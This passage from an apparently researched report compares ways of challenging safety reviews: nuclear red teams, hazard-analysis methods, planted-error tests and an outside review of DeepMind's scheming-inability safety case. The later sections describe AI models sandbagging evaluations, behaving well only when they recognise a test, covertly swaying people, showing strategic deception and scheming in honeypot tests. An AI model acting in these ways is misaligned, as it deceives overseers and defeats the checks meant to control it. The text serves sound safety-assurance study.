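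The critics should report to the operator's most senior nuclear safety director and, through that person, have direct access to the board. They should be free to look at anything that affects safety, and they can carry out unannounced inspections. They should be able to advise managers to halt an activity if necessary, though they can't order a halt themselves. Inspectors also look for arrangements under which certain steps, such as putting equipment back into service, need the critics' agreement.

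ONR also suggests that managers should have to answer any formal letter of concern and record their reasons if they decide not to act. The board should see the actions that result from a challenge and track them until they are complete. The Genesis red team lacked this kind of follow-up.

The US red teams have a firmer legal basis and bring in experts from other laboratories. The British critics are the operator's employees, contractors or appointees, but they have more influence over daily work because they can intervene while it is under way.

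### Does repeated review cost too much?

In 2025 the British government asked a taskforce led by the economist John Fingleton how to make nuclear projects faster and cheaper without making them less safe. According to its interim report (Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce, 2025), most operators use "three lines of defence". The people who run the plant manage its risks, a separate internal team checks their work, and outside experts appointed by the operator check it again. The regulator then makes its own assessment.

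Fingleton (2025) argues in the final report, *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, that these layers often duplicate one another. In the defence sector, he writes, people undervalue the checks made by Rolls-Royce, the technical authority, so the second and third lines both re-examine the technical detail. This makes safety cases longer and slower to approve, and leaves experts less time for other problems. He wants the first line to do most of the technical review. The second would check the process and look closely only at high-risk areas, and the third would check that management arrangements work.

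This partly conflicts with ONR's guidance that independent challenge should duplicate other checks to a degree that suits the hazard. Fingleton still supports some forms of challenge. He wants ONR and the Environment Agency to appoint internal critics for important projects to question decisions that are too cautious.

The published evidence for the complaint is limited. Campaign groups in the ONR-NGO Forum (2025) objected that the interim report claimed to have evidence but presented none. The final report gives case studies but does not cite the supporting evidence, partly so that people could speak openly. In one case study, a change of regulators led to the withdrawal of an approved plan for removing asbestos from an old reactor at Winfrith. The site operator had to get a second licence, and a year's delay cost about £8.5 million. That looks wasteful, but it concerns permission from regulators,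 not repeated review of a safety case.

ONR accepted part of the criticism. Grant (2025), in *Response to the Nuclear Task Force Interim Report*, defended independent assessment by the regulator but agreed that operators rarely challenge its decisions. After the final report, ONR (2025) said it was ready to remove "any unnecessary burden" while keeping rigorous safety standards. The UK government accepted the recommendations in principle. In *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), it promises concise safety cases that operators understand and own, calls the changes "not deregulation" and expects regulators to publish revised guidance in December 2026.

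Fingleton is probably right that a third team reading the same calculation in the same way adds little. Several layers of review did not prevent the loss of the Nimrod. But Fingleton's remedy is risky because it would make later reviewers concentrate on process, as the red team for Mars Polar Lander mostly did. At Sandia, a further technical review found an error that earlier ones had missed, because the reviewer came from outside.

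Cutting reviews that repeat the same method with similar people would make more sense than cutting those that use a different model or bring in someone with different experience. The government wants everyone to reject decisions that add "cost and delay with little meaningful benefit", but the benefit of a review, like that of any safety test, is hard to know in advance.

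## Experiments on missed hazards and assigned critics

Researchers can measure what a safety review misses if they know something the reviewers don't. For example, they can hide a past accident from the analysts or insert an error into a document. They can also have several teams analyze the same plant and compare their findings. Such studies are rare, and many come from people who invented or teach one of the methods being tested.

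### Seven analyses of one ammonia store

In the ASSURANCE project, which the European Union funded around 2000, seven teams separately assessed the risks of the same ammonia storage plant. Risø National Laboratory in Denmark and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre organised the exercise and did not aim to show that one method was best. Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues (2002) summarise the results in *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments*.

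The teams' estimates of how often the same accident would happen differed widely, in some cases by orders of magnitude. The teams also disagreed about the consequences, but they agreed fairly well on how to rank the accidents. A ranking by consequences alone, however, could differ completely from one that also included probability.

Nobody knows the true frequencies, so the exercise could not show which team was right. But if two estimates differ by a factor of 100, at least one of them is wrong by a factor of ten or more. A regulator normally receives only one analysis, so it cannot see such a discrepancy.

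### A past event hidden from the analysts

The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a US research body for power companies, came closer to measuring missed hazards when it compared FMEA, fault trees, HAZOP, STPA and the lesser-known purpose graph analysis on digital control systems for nuclear plants. One test case was high-pressure coolant injection, which pumps water into a reactor that is losing coolant while its pressure is still high. Thomas, in *Generating Executable Software Requirements through Hazard Analysis*, calls this a blind study of which methods could identify the accident.

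EPRI concluded that no single method was good enough for digital systems, and suggested combining two existing ones. Sandia National Laboratories later combined STPA with fault trees. Leveson and Thomas, who support STPA, are more enthusiastic about it. They write in their STPA handbook that in some comparisons where the analysts did not know about a past accident, only STPA found its cause. They are probably referring to the EPRI study, among others. EPRI had no obvious reason to favour one method, but Leveson created STPA, and Thomas developed it further in his MIT thesis, *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis*.

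One hidden event is also a very small test. Suppose five methods are equally good, and each has an independent 20 per cent chance of finding a given event. The chance that exactly one of them finds it is 5 × 0.2 × 0.8⁴ = 41 per cent, and that method will then look better than the other four. The evidence for a method is stronger if it does best in several such tests, provided its supporters did not choose which tests to report.

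### HAZOP and STPA at a fertilizer plant

In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, Leveson considers a 2022 study at a fertilizer plant the most scientific comparison of HAZOP with STPA. Thomas co-wrote the study, which examined a system that removed carbon dioxide from gas using automatic controls and human operators.

An experienced HAZOP team analysed the system before it went into operation and produced 436 actions, and independent reviewers looked for omissions. A hydrogen fire later broke out. The HAZOP team had missed the need to shut a seal gas supply valve when another unit, the methanator, tripped. An STPA team that didn't know about the fire then analysed the same system, using only information from before start-up, and anticipated the causes and the corrective actions. According to Leveson, the STPA team was less than half the size of the HAZOP team, had less than half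 the time and knew the system less well.

This result is impressive, but the test was biased against HAZOP. The researchers used a system on which a HAZOP had already missed something, so HAZOP could not have outperformed STPA. A fairer study would also include accidents at plants where engineers had used STPA. It would count every recommendation each team made, since a team that lists thousands of scenarios will probably include the one that happened. The STPA team could also ask questions about the system, and if the people who answered knew about the fire, their answers might have pointed towards it.

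STPA could still plausibly do better on hazards like this one, because the analyst works through combinations of conditions systematically. Thomas gives the example of a valve that can shut off the main steam line in a nuclear plant. Whether closing it is safe depends on four conditions: whether a steam generator tube has ruptured, whether the feedwater pipe has, whether the steam line has, and whether other cooling systems are adequate. For each of the 2⁴ = 16 combinations, the analyst asks whether closing the valve would be dangerous and whether not closing it would be.

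In seven of the 16 combinations of conditions, something has ruptured and the other cooling is inadequate. Leaving the valve open is then dangerous, but so is closing it, because that would cut off the only working cooling. The analyst finds this conflict by filling in a table, without first having to imagine the accident, although somebody still has to think of the right four conditions.

### Comparisons by other people

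*A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques for Safety-Critical Software* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) reports a study at the University of Stuttgart in which 21 students applied STPA, fault trees and FMEA to train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-avoidance system. The students found more kinds of software safety requirement with STPA, but STPA took beginners longer. They found the three methods about equally easy to understand and use. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner were also developing software for STPA, so they had some stake in the result.

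In *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA Safety Analysis Methods*, Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2019) applied both methods to the same system for preventing car collisions and got similar results. At the Loviisa nuclear plant in Finland, analysts used STPA on a backup cooling system and found every hazard scenario that earlier analysts had found by combining several methods. This suggests that STPA can replace a mixture of older methods, but not that it finds more hazards than they do.

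Staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) tried STPA in seminars and workshops. *Investigation of the Use of System-Theoretic Process Analysis at the NRC* (Thomas, Birla and colleagues, 2021) reports that the 59 participants ranged from summer hires to engineers with more than 20 years' experience. They found real flaws in control systems that teams using traditional methods had overlooked. However, this was a training programme with opinion surveys and no comparison group, and Thomas was the lead investigator. Participants also wrote that the NRC did not understand well what makes an STPA good or bad.

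Most of these studies can't separate the effect of a method from the skill of the people using it. Researchers who study operator error have a better design, which gives the same method to more than one team. In one US study, nine teams used various methods to predict how control-room crews would handle emergencies, and the organisers compared the predictions with what real crews did in a simulator. Four of the methods each went to two teams, and teams with the same method sometimes disagreed. With only one team per method, researchers could easily credit a method for results that came from a skilled team.

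### Judging a method by a famous accident

Much of the evidence for new methods is weaker than the evidence from these experiments. Osborne, Hawkins and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding safety engineering practice*, complain that proposed improvements are often just new variants of existing methods, and that people evaluate them only by asking whether they could have prevented a famous accident. They call this "YAAPing", a disparaging term from an earlier paper by Rae and colleagues.

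The explosion at Shell's Moerdijk chemical plant in 2014 shows why such evidence is weak. Leveson uses the accident to argue for treating safety as a problem of control. Workers were warming up a reactor with ethylbenzene, which everyone believed would not react with the catalyst. Scientists had once confirmed this in a test, but the catalyst's composition had since changed and nobody repeated the test. The protection system then closed the gas outlet, as its designers intended, and the pressure rose until the reactor exploded.

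An analyst who knows about the explosion will naturally ask whether anyone retested the catalyst. Before the explosion, the analyst would have had to pick this out from many assumptions about the plant. The EPRI and fertilizer studies partly avoid this problem because their analysts did not know what had happened, but the organisers who chose the cases did.

Osborne and colleagues also think that people introduce new methods without finding out what is wrong with current practice. A checklist helps if engineers are skipping steps in a good procedure, but not if the procedure is wrong. On the Nimrod, QinetiQ signed off the safety case without reading the reports, and a better hazard analysis would not have changed that. Osborne and colleagues want researchers to compare what a project's safety work is meant to achieve with what its procedures require and what engineers do.

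This criticism is fair, and it also applies to York's own guidance on assurance deficits, which came with no reported trial. The techniques in BS EN 61508, a well-known general standard for safety-related control systems, are not much better supported. Osborne and colleagues say they are based on the committee's expert judgement and not on an evaluation of data.

### Devil's advocates and sincere dissenters

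Psychologists and management researchers have studied a simpler kind of critic than a red team, the devil's advocate, whom a group appoints to argue against its plan. In a related technique called dialectical inquiry, one side also presents a rival plan based on opposite assumptions.

*Effects of Devil's Advocacy and Dialectical Inquiry on Decision Making* (Schwenk, 1990) combined the results of earlier experiments. People who heard a devil's advocate made better decisions than people who only received an expert's recommendation. Dialectical inquiry had no such clear advantage. An organisation that can't produce a full counter-case may therefore still benefit from a good critique, at least in the kinds of business problem that most of these experiments used.

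The psychologist Charlan Nemeth doubted that assigning someone to disagree could replace real disagreement. In *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), Nemeth, Brown and Rogers compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate. The group either did not know the advocate's real opinion, knew that the advocate agreed with the assigned position, or knew that the advocate disagreed with it. People produced more and better solutions with the sincere dissenter than with any of the three advocates. In a related experiment, a devil's advocate prompted people to think of further reasons for their original view.

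The two findings are compatible because Schwenk mostly compared a devil's advocate with no critic, while Nemeth compared one with a sincere critic. A manager who has no sincere dissenter might still appoint a devil's advocate, but should not appoint one in place of an engineer who already has doubts. The Phoenix lander's manager seems to have understood this, since he chose people who were really sceptical of the old design.

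It is less clear how far Nemeth's result applies to red teams. Her groups discussed questions on which opinions could reasonably differ, and she measured the ideas people had. A red team can often show that it is right. If it finds a closed valve below a relief valve, it doesn't matter whether the person who found it was playing an assigned role. Sincerity probably matters more when the dispute is about a norm, such as whether one test a year is enough, because no test will settle that dispute.

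### How far students resemble engineers

Many of these experiments used students, which matters less when the method is new to everyone. Salman, Misirli and Juristo (2015), in *Are Students Representatives of Professionals in Software Engineering Experiments?*, found that students and professionals wrote code of similar quality when both used an unfamiliar way of programming. The NRC had a similar experience with STPA. The facilitator saw no serious barrier to learning the method, and some of the best performers were specialists in an older kind of risk analysis.

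Students are a poorer substitute when finding the hazard depends on knowing the system. In a tiny trial reported in *Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders* (2026), a programmer and two clinical psychologists read a software specification without being warned that it contained three planted flaws. All three readers noticed the ethical problem, a surveillance feature with a buried opt-out. Only the programmer noticed a security hole that would let an attacker tamper with database commands. The programmer also came close to spotting a logical contradiction, which the psychologists missed completely.

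Three readers provide only very weak evidence, but the result is consistent with what happened on Genesis, where an electrical engineer misread mechanical drawings. Students also don't have to meet a delivery date or worry about annoying a manager, so experiments with them may overestimate how willing a company's engineers would be to criticise their own product or listen to someone who does.

### Red-teamed theses

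Ferris, Camelia and colleagues (2022), in *Red-Teaming as a Research Validation Method for Systems Engineering Thesis Students*, tried red teams on two master's theses at a British university. One student proposed a more flexible way for the Finnish military to buy equipment. Project managers with more than 20 years of military service criticised the proposal by email, and the student revised it several times. The other student designed a model contract for maintaining warships. Four specialists agreed to review it, but only one replied in time.

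The article describes no comparison group, and two of its authors wrote the theses, but it is still useful for the practical problems it reports. The students had only ten weeks, and suitable critics were hard to find. Ferris and colleagues warn of a "friends and family" problem, in which people choose reviewers who are likely to respond rather than those who know the subject. They also cite a finding from computer security that a red team that has broken in once seldom looks as hard for a second way in. That finding is a reason to use several small teams, or to tell a team to keep looking after its first success.

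### Chatbots as critics and analysts

In *Human-Robot Red Teaming for Safety-Aware Reasoning*, Sheetz, Zemler and colleagues (2025), from NASA and the University of Michigan, wanted people and robots to question a robot's assumptions together. They started with a simple list of situations that a robot might meet and actions it could take. A scripted chatbot, playing the red team, asked what could happen after each action, which assumptions the action depended on and what the list left out. ChatGPT suggested answers as the blue team, and one of the researchers picked two to five changes at each stage.

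After five rounds of questions, the researchers gave the improved lists to planning software, which had to complete tasks despite random problems. It succeeded in 350 of 400 tasks (87.5 per cent). The success rate was 100 per cent for household repairs but 64 per cent for protecting people from a nuclear missile, a scenario borrowed from a film. Two real robots then faced hazards in 12 trials and responded properly in ten. In both failures, poor lighting made the robot's camera register colours wrongly, so the robot did not detect the hazard.

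In a separate test with a simulated team of robots on Mars, success stopped improving after about six rounds, when the questions had begun to repeat. Sheetz and colleagues take this as a sign that the list contained enough ways of dealing with risk, but it could equally mean that the chatbot had run out of questions. The rising scores show that questioning improved the lists, but the researchers did not compare their method with an ordinary FMEA or HAZOP. They plan to recruit independent experts, which would help because one of the researchers chose the blue team's changes.

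In *AI-assisted HAZOP*, prepared for a 2026 safety symposium, Fulford, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025) had a language model carry out the early stages of a HAZOP on a portable system for producing drinking water. They split the task into steps and gave the model worked examples. Experts on the system then judged the results for coverage, accuracy and usefulness. Expert review is better at catching nonsense than at finding what is missing, because the experts may overlook the same hazards as the model. Hiding a known fault in the design, as EPRI did with a past event, would test both the model and the experts.

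### What a clean review is worth

Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that a system has a serious flaw, and that a red team would find the flaw half the time. The team finds nothing if there is no flaw, which has a probability of 0.7, or if there is a flaw and the team misses it, which has a probability of 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. After a clean review, the chance that the system is flawed is therefore

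0.15 / (0.15 + 0.7) = 0.15 / 0.85 ≈ 18 per cent.

The review has been worthwhile because the chance of the flaw has fallen from 30 per cent, but nearly one in five such systems still has it. The result depends heavily on how good the team is.

| Chance that the team finds the flaw, if there is one | Chance of a flaw after a clean review |
|---|---|
| 10% | 28% |
| 50% | 18% |
| 90% | 4% |

A second team that also finds half of all flaws, independently of the first, would reduce the 18 per cent to about 10. If the second team uses the same method and misses the same flaws, the figure stays at 18 per cent however many hours it works. The two US weapons laboratories' computer models are kept different for this reason.

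For an AI model, the chance of detecting a flaw may depend on the test. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) states that models now more often distinguish tests from real use. If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, a review of its behaviour that finds no flaw might leave the chance of one close to the original 30 per cent.

Review teams should report how likely they were to find a serious flaw, but most don't know. An obvious way to estimate this is to plant known flaws in the material they review and count how many they find.

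### Planting errors on purpose

In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) propose doing this to the people who make the decision. They worry that managers approve AI systems under time pressure, and that AI-written safety documents can look coherent when nobody understands them. Their example is an imaginary robot maker whose managers must decide whether to invest more in safety controls for an AI coding agent.

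Barrett and colleagues have designed several tests for decision-makers but have not yet tried them. In one, an expert plants two or three serious errors in a plausible analysis of the system. To pass, the decision-maker must find and explain all of them without knowing how many there are. There is no penalty for well-argued false alarms. In other tests, the decision-maker predicts each red-team result before it arrives, or spends 90 minutes looking for new defeaters without help from AI.

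With so few errors, the result would depend heavily on luck. A manager with an 80 per cent chance of spotting each error would pass a three-error test only about half the time, since 0.8³ = 0.51. One with a 50 per cent chance would pass one time in eight. The test is probably better at exposing someone who has not read the analysis than at measuring how well a careful reader understands it.

Planting more errors would give a better measurement, and the same method, which software engineers call error seeding, would work on a red team. Suppose a team finds six of ten planted errors and 12 genuine ones. If it found the same share of both, there were about 20 genuine errors, and about eight remain. This estimate is too low if the planted errors were easier to find than the genuine ones, which seems likely because whoever plants an error has to think of it first.

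Most planted errors would be false statements, as was the Nimrod safety case's claim that a fire suppression system protected the dry bay. A missing hazard is harder to plant because nothing on the page looks wrong. The organisers could instead delete a known hazard from a copy of the hazard log, along with everything that refers to it, and see whether anyone notices that it is missing.

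## Google DeepMind's scheming inability safety case: an outside review

In May 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case for its language model Gemini 2.5 Pro, arguing that the model was unable to cause severe harm by scheming. Six outside reviewers examined the argument and published the results in April 2026 as *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Nobody had planted errors for them to find, so the value of their review depends on how good their objections are.

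Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) defines scheming as covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned objectives. A model is misaligned if its objectives differ from what its developers intended. Situational awareness is a model's ability to work out and use relevant details of its deployment setting. The safety case also depends on stealth, the ability to get around basic oversight.

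### The argument for inability

The top claim is that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". This spares DeepMind from having to show that the model is aligned, which would be harder. The argument has two branches:

- To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both the stealth of a top human and at least basic situational awareness.
- Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.

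If both statements are true, the top claim follows. Similarly, if a burglar needs both a key and an alarm code, we only need to show that he lacks one of them to conclude that he cannot break in.

For the first branch, DeepMind considered sabotage of code, research and decisions. It cited "expert consensus" that a model would need situational awareness. For stealth, it argued that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging a company, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill.

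The evidence for the second branch came from five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. In one stealth test, the model works in customer support and could resolve more tickets by breaking the rules, while a separate system makes occasional checks. In one test of situational awareness, a setting limits the length of the model's answers, and the model has to notice and change this setting to complete its task. Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly overall. DeepMind expected the safety case to hold for the model's immediate successors for four months.

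### How the reviewers worked

The reviewers each spent about a day a week on the review for three months, or about four person-months in total. Between them they knew about system safety, machine learning, AI testing and governance, though some had never worked on a safety case. DeepMind clarified the top claim before they began and could comment on a draft near the end. Otherwise the reviewers relied on published documents. METR, a research organisation, had more contact with the developer when it reviewed risk reports by the AI company Anthropic.

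The reviewers used Assurance 2.0, the method in which an open doubt leaves a claim unsupported. Robin Bloomfield, who helped create Assurance 2.0, co-wrote the paper, so the team had some reason to favour the method's standards. However, the reviewers were independent of DeepMind and set out to show that the model was not safe to deploy, as Leveson recommends.

Each reviewer first read the safety case alone and listed any doubts. Together, the lists contained many of the problems the team later worked out in detail. Reviewers with more experience of AI and safety work found more of these problems. The team then checked the scope and logic, mapped routes to harm, weighed the evidence and wrote arguments for the opposite conclusion.

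At the end, the reviewers returned to their first lists and found some points they had not pursued. One was that the safety case deals with whether the model can scheme, not whether it tends to. Another was that DeepMind called it an inability argument although it relied partly on human oversight. The reviewers think that, with closer contact, they could have rejected the safety case early and asked for the missing information before doing more work.

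### What the safety case left undefined

DeepMind did not define "severe harm" in the safety case. In another paper, it described severe harm as incidents that "significantly harm humanity" and left the exact threshold to society. The reviewers couldn't test a claim without a threshold, so they defined severe harm as a single incident that costs more than $1 billion, kills more than 100 people or causes thousands of casualties. Others might choose a different threshold, but readers can check an incident against this one.

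DeepMind also did not specify what "the model" included. The reviewers mapped the wider system as 11 components, including memory, tools, monitors and the people who approve the work, and concluded that DeepMind had tested only the language model. The bench test of the relief valve similarly left out the shut-off valve below it.

DeepMind was just as vague about the deployment. It wrote of "internal deployment" without specifying which teams would use the model, for what tasks or under what supervision. The term might have meant deployment within DeepMind alone or across all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs Search, Android and Chrome. A mistake in one of those products could affect billions of people.

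The top claim was also broader than the argument for it, covering severe harm of any kind when the text mostly discussed severe harm through scheming. DeepMind apparently chose the broad wording deliberately, assuming that oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model schemed. The claim therefore depended heavily on the quality of the oversight, but the reviewers found no description of who would review the model's work or who could stop it.

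### Routes to harm that need no scheming

The reviewers identified four routes to severe harm. In the first, a misaligned model weakens safety systems that a later model exploits, and in the second, a misaligned model causes the harm itself. The other two can happen even if the model is aligned.

In the first of these, employees gradually come to rely on the model too much. They begin by giving it small coding jobs, and because its work is good, they give it more freedom and check it less. Eventually nobody understands the software well enough to notice or correct a fault. The Nimrod's operators became used to fuel leaks in a similar way.

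In the second, an employee makes a mistake. For example, the reviewers describe an engineer who lets a coding assistant change the settings of a live service. The change passes automatic checks, and a colleague approves it without noticing that it makes an outage more likely. Ordinary variations in traffic then cause failures that spread to hospitals, airlines and payment companies. The model only needs to be able to write code, so this could happen even if DeepMind's test results were right.

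The reviewers judge the second route moderately plausible without extra safeguards, but they give no frequencies. The top claim doesn't mention scheming, so DeepMind could not fairly object that an honest accident has nothing to do with scheming.

### CrowdStrike and Knight Capital

DeepMind's comparison with employees rests on the premise that humans under default oversight "cannot cause severe harm". DeepMind labelled its evidence for this "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short paragraph of reasoning. They looked for counter-examples and chose two.

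Two software accidents caused large losses without any stealth. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. The reviewers put the losses at $2 billion or more in the UK alone, although the headline of the article they cite says the outage "could cost" up to £2.3 billion. On 1 August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million.

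A single counterexample is enough to disprove the premise if it is taken literally, and the CrowdStrike case is probably one. Knight Capital's losses were less than half of the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold, so that case is more useful as a warning about speed. The firm's software sent about 1,500 orders a second, and an AI system could also do a great deal of damage before anyone stopped it.

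DeepMind could reply that it meant deliberate sabotage and that both of these were accidents. This weakens the counter-examples but does not invalidate them, since a colleague who approves a harmful change made by mistake might also approve one made on purpose. The reviewers mention a closer parallel only briefly: the French bank Société Générale, which lost billions of euros in 2008 through a trader who had deliberately hidden his positions. But hiding them took some skill, so that case partly supports DeepMind's view that a saboteur needs stealth.

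The accidents' relevance to AI also depends on what the model can access and how much work it does. CrowdStrike's update went to millions of computers, while a model that only drafts memos has no comparable way to cause harm. If one approved change in ten million causes a severe outage, a company that makes a million changes a year would expect one such outage a decade. If AI increased the number of changes tenfold, the company would expect one a year. Human oversight that has seemed adequate for years can therefore be too weak for AI.

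### How strongly the tests support the claim

The reviewers next asked how much the test results should increase confidence in DeepMind's claims. They used the likelihood ratio, one of several "confirmation measures" for evidence. It is the probability of a result if a claim is true, divided by the probability of that result if the claim is false.

Suppose a model without stealth fails a certain test 95 per cent of the time, and a model with stealth fails it 5 per cent of the time. Failure is 0.95 / 0.05 = 19 times as likely if the model lacks stealth. If someone thought beforehand that the model was equally likely to have stealth or lack it, and the model fails, they should be 95 per cent confident that it lacks stealth.

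But the test might also require good planning, so a stealthy model that plans badly would often fail it. If stealthy models fail half the time, the ratio is only 0.95 / 0.5 = 1.9, and confidence rises to about 66 per cent. The reviewers raised this objection to the customer-support test, which a model can fail because it is bad at planning or at the support work.

Ratios from independent tests multiply, so eleven tests with a ratio of 2 each would give 2¹¹ = 2,048, which is very strong evidence. But the reviewers found that nine of the eleven situational awareness tests checked much the same thing: whether the model notices that it must change a configuration file. They counted about three distinct tests. If the nine always gave the same result, the combined ratio would be only 2³ = 8.

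The reviewers used verbal ratings rather than publishing ratios of their own, because they thought the probabilities were too subjective and the tests too closely related.

| Claim in the safety case | How strongly the evidence supports it |
|---|---|
| The stealth tests reflect the stealth that real scheming requires. | Moderately |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro does worse than humans on the stealth tests. | Moderately |
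| It lacks top human-level stealth. | Weakly |
| A model that fails the situational awareness tests lacks basic situational awareness. | Weakly |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro fails those tests. | Moderately |
| It lacks sufficient situational awareness. | Weakly |

The evidence is stronger for what the model did in the tests than for what it could do once deployed. With more tools, a longer memory or more information from its users, it might do things it did not do in a short test.

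The two people who did this work valued the exercise because it made them examine the evidence from different angles, but they found that "the outputs were not directly useful". This is understandable, because the main dispute was about whether the tests measured the right abilities, and a number would only have restated each person's opinion. Even the verbal ratings were not entirely consistent, since one appendix treats two of the stealth tests as weak evidence for DeepMind's claim and another treats them as weak evidence against it.

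### Defeaters and counter-cases

Two reviewers went through the argument step by step, each taking one branch and then criticising the other's work. Their published list contains 20 defeaters, ten of which DeepMind had already raised. For example, it had noted that an AI system may work too fast for human oversight, that companies may save money by supervising AI less closely than they supervise people, and that it had compared the model with very few humans.

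DeepMind recorded these doubts but did not resolve them. It maintained that the safety case would hold in the near future, but it did not estimate the remaining risks or explain why they were acceptable. The Nimrod safety case similarly left hazards open, although DeepMind deserves credit for publishing its doubts.

In one of their own defeaters, the reviewers wanted DeepMind to show that the model lacked both stealth and situational awareness, instead of at least one. This is unnecessary if severe harm requires both. But if one ability is enough, a model that lacks the other could still cause severe harm. DeepMind's version gives some protection against a mistake in one set of tests, but not against a mistake in the theory that both abilities are necessary.

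The reviewers then wrote three counter-cases, in which they argue that DeepMind has not shown that Gemini 2.5 Pro can't cause severe harm. They do not argue that it will.

The first counter-case is that the tests cannot support so strong a claim. A model might deliberately do badly on them (sandbagging), and DeepMind offered no argument to rule this out. In their summary, the reviewers criticise the lack of "a proof", which is probably too much to ask, but DeepMind could have looked for evidence. The number of tests also limits the conclusions they can support. Google's later tests of Gemini 3 Pro used 50 attempts, and a model that fails all 50 attempts at a task could still succeed about 6 per cent of the time. The reviewers point out that safety-critical industries often want failure probabilities of around one in a billion. No feasible number of such tests could show that a model meets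 that norm, though the norm may not suit language models.

The second counter-case is that DeepMind relied on human oversight without showing that it works. People grow tired of alerts, trust automated systems too readily and cannot read everything an AI system produces. The reviewers also cite a DeepMind experiment in which models swayed people's decisions 35 to 56 per cent of the time without detection.

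The third counter-case is that DeepMind tested a product but gave no evidence about its own organisation. Good test scores would not have shown, for example, how DeepMind controls updates to the model, who checks the test software, or who can delay a release when there is commercial pressure.

### DeepMind's later work

The published review describes no comments from DeepMind on the draft. The reviewers praised the safety case as clear and unusually open, and wrote that its gaps reflected the state of the field rather than a failing specific to DeepMind.

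The reviewers were also unsure whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on deployment or meant it as research, and they judged it by the stricter standard for deployment. Some evidence suggests this was too strict. The September 2025 version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, its rules for managing severe risks from AI, takes an exploratory approach to misalignment, with no explicit criteria for accepting risk.

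Google used the scheming inability argument when it assessed a later model, Gemini 3 Pro. Outside testers found that the model had a "substantial propensity for strategic deception" in certain limited circumstances. Google replied that this was very unlikely to cause severe harm because the model had too little stealth and situational awareness. Any doubt about whether severe harm requires both abilities therefore applies to that reply too.

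Newer models have replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro, and DeepMind's four-month limit had passed long before the review came out. Gemini 3 Pro solved three of the 11 situational awareness tests and one of four stealth tests in November 2025, much like its predecessor. (Google's report gives the number of stealth tests as four in one place and five in another.) These results do not show what later models can do. DeepMind is also working to build some of the abilities whose absence the safety case relied on, because better planning and awareness of context make a model more useful.

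Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) answers some of the reviewers' questions. It defines internal deployment as use by Google employees, and singles out high-risk uses such as building security systems or automating AI research. If a model is stealthy and situationally aware enough that Google cannot rule out it undermining human control, Google will periodically assess the remaining risk, but it requires a safety case only at higher "critical" levels of ability. The framework's glossary still does not define severe harm. This version came out ten days before the review, so it is unclear whether the reviewers' draft influenced it.

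DeepMind researchers have also begun to test whether models tend to scheme, one of the points the reviewers had not pursued. In *Realistic honeypot evaluations for scheming propensity*, Krakovna, Lindner and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini models coding tasks in Google's own alignment research software, with opportunities to misbehave. The models did not scheme unprompted in a real internal setting, but they sometimes did when researchers gave them a hidden goal or encouraged them to act more independently. Although these tests are closer to real use than the 2025 ones, they show only what the models did in the situations tested and do not establish that the models were incapable of causing harm.

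### Do AI developers misuse safety terms?

Some safety engineers object to how AI companies use the term "safety case". In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (April 2025), Khlaaf and Myers West accused AI laboratories of "safety revisionism", meaning that they borrow established terms and weaken them. The paper mainly concerns military AI and predates the Gemini safety case, but it criticises an earlier version of DeepMind's framework.

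In that version, DeepMind proposed to set a target for safeguards based on a safety case. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that this is backwards, because society should first decide how much risk it will accept, and engineers should then use a safety case to show that a system meets that limit. They add that a safety case must concern a specific use in a specific setting. The reviewers' complaints about "severe harm" and "internal deployment" illustrate both problems. Google's 2026 definition, an assessable argument that severe risks "have been reduced to an acceptable level", is closer to the traditional one, but Google still decides what is acceptable.

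They make a similar complaint about red teaming, which in AI has come to mean probing a model for harmful outputs. They think this is closer to stress testing than to the realistic attacks that computer security teams stage. Their more important point is that testers learn little about safety from such probing unless they know where people will use the model and what harm it could do there.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, are more sympathetic. They see rigour in AI researchers' tests, but object that AI safety cases tend to begin when the model is finished. Engineers consider an aircraft safe because of decisions they made throughout its design, not merely because it did not crash in testing. A safety case for AI should likewise cover how developers chose the training data and methods, and continue until they retire the model. AI developers who use the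 term "safety case" without adopting any of these practices can't cite the record of safety cases in other industries as a reason to trust their own.

Feakins and colleagues also criticise a proposal to review each safety case alongside a "risk case", an argument that the system is dangerous. They note that the Ministry of Defence considered and rejected risk cases. This objection is less convincing, because Haddon-Cave meant his "Risk Cases" to replace safety cases. The reviewers used their counter-cases to challenge DeepMind's existing safety case and to draw attention to the organisational evidence it lacked.

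## Anthropic's risk reports: internal and external reviewers

Google DeepMind's reviewers worked mostly from published documents, but Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has let critics read confidential material and question its staff. It has published risk reports since October 2025. Employees who had not written the first report reviewed it, as did METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models.

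### What the reports argue

The first report, by Anthropic (2025), concerns sabotage: harmful actions that a model takes by itself and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. It leaves out people who misuse a model on purpose. The top claim is that this risk was "very low, but not completely negligible" for Claude Opus 4. Three general claims support it:

- Opus 4 is unreliable at very complex tasks, especially those that need more than tens of minutes of independent work.
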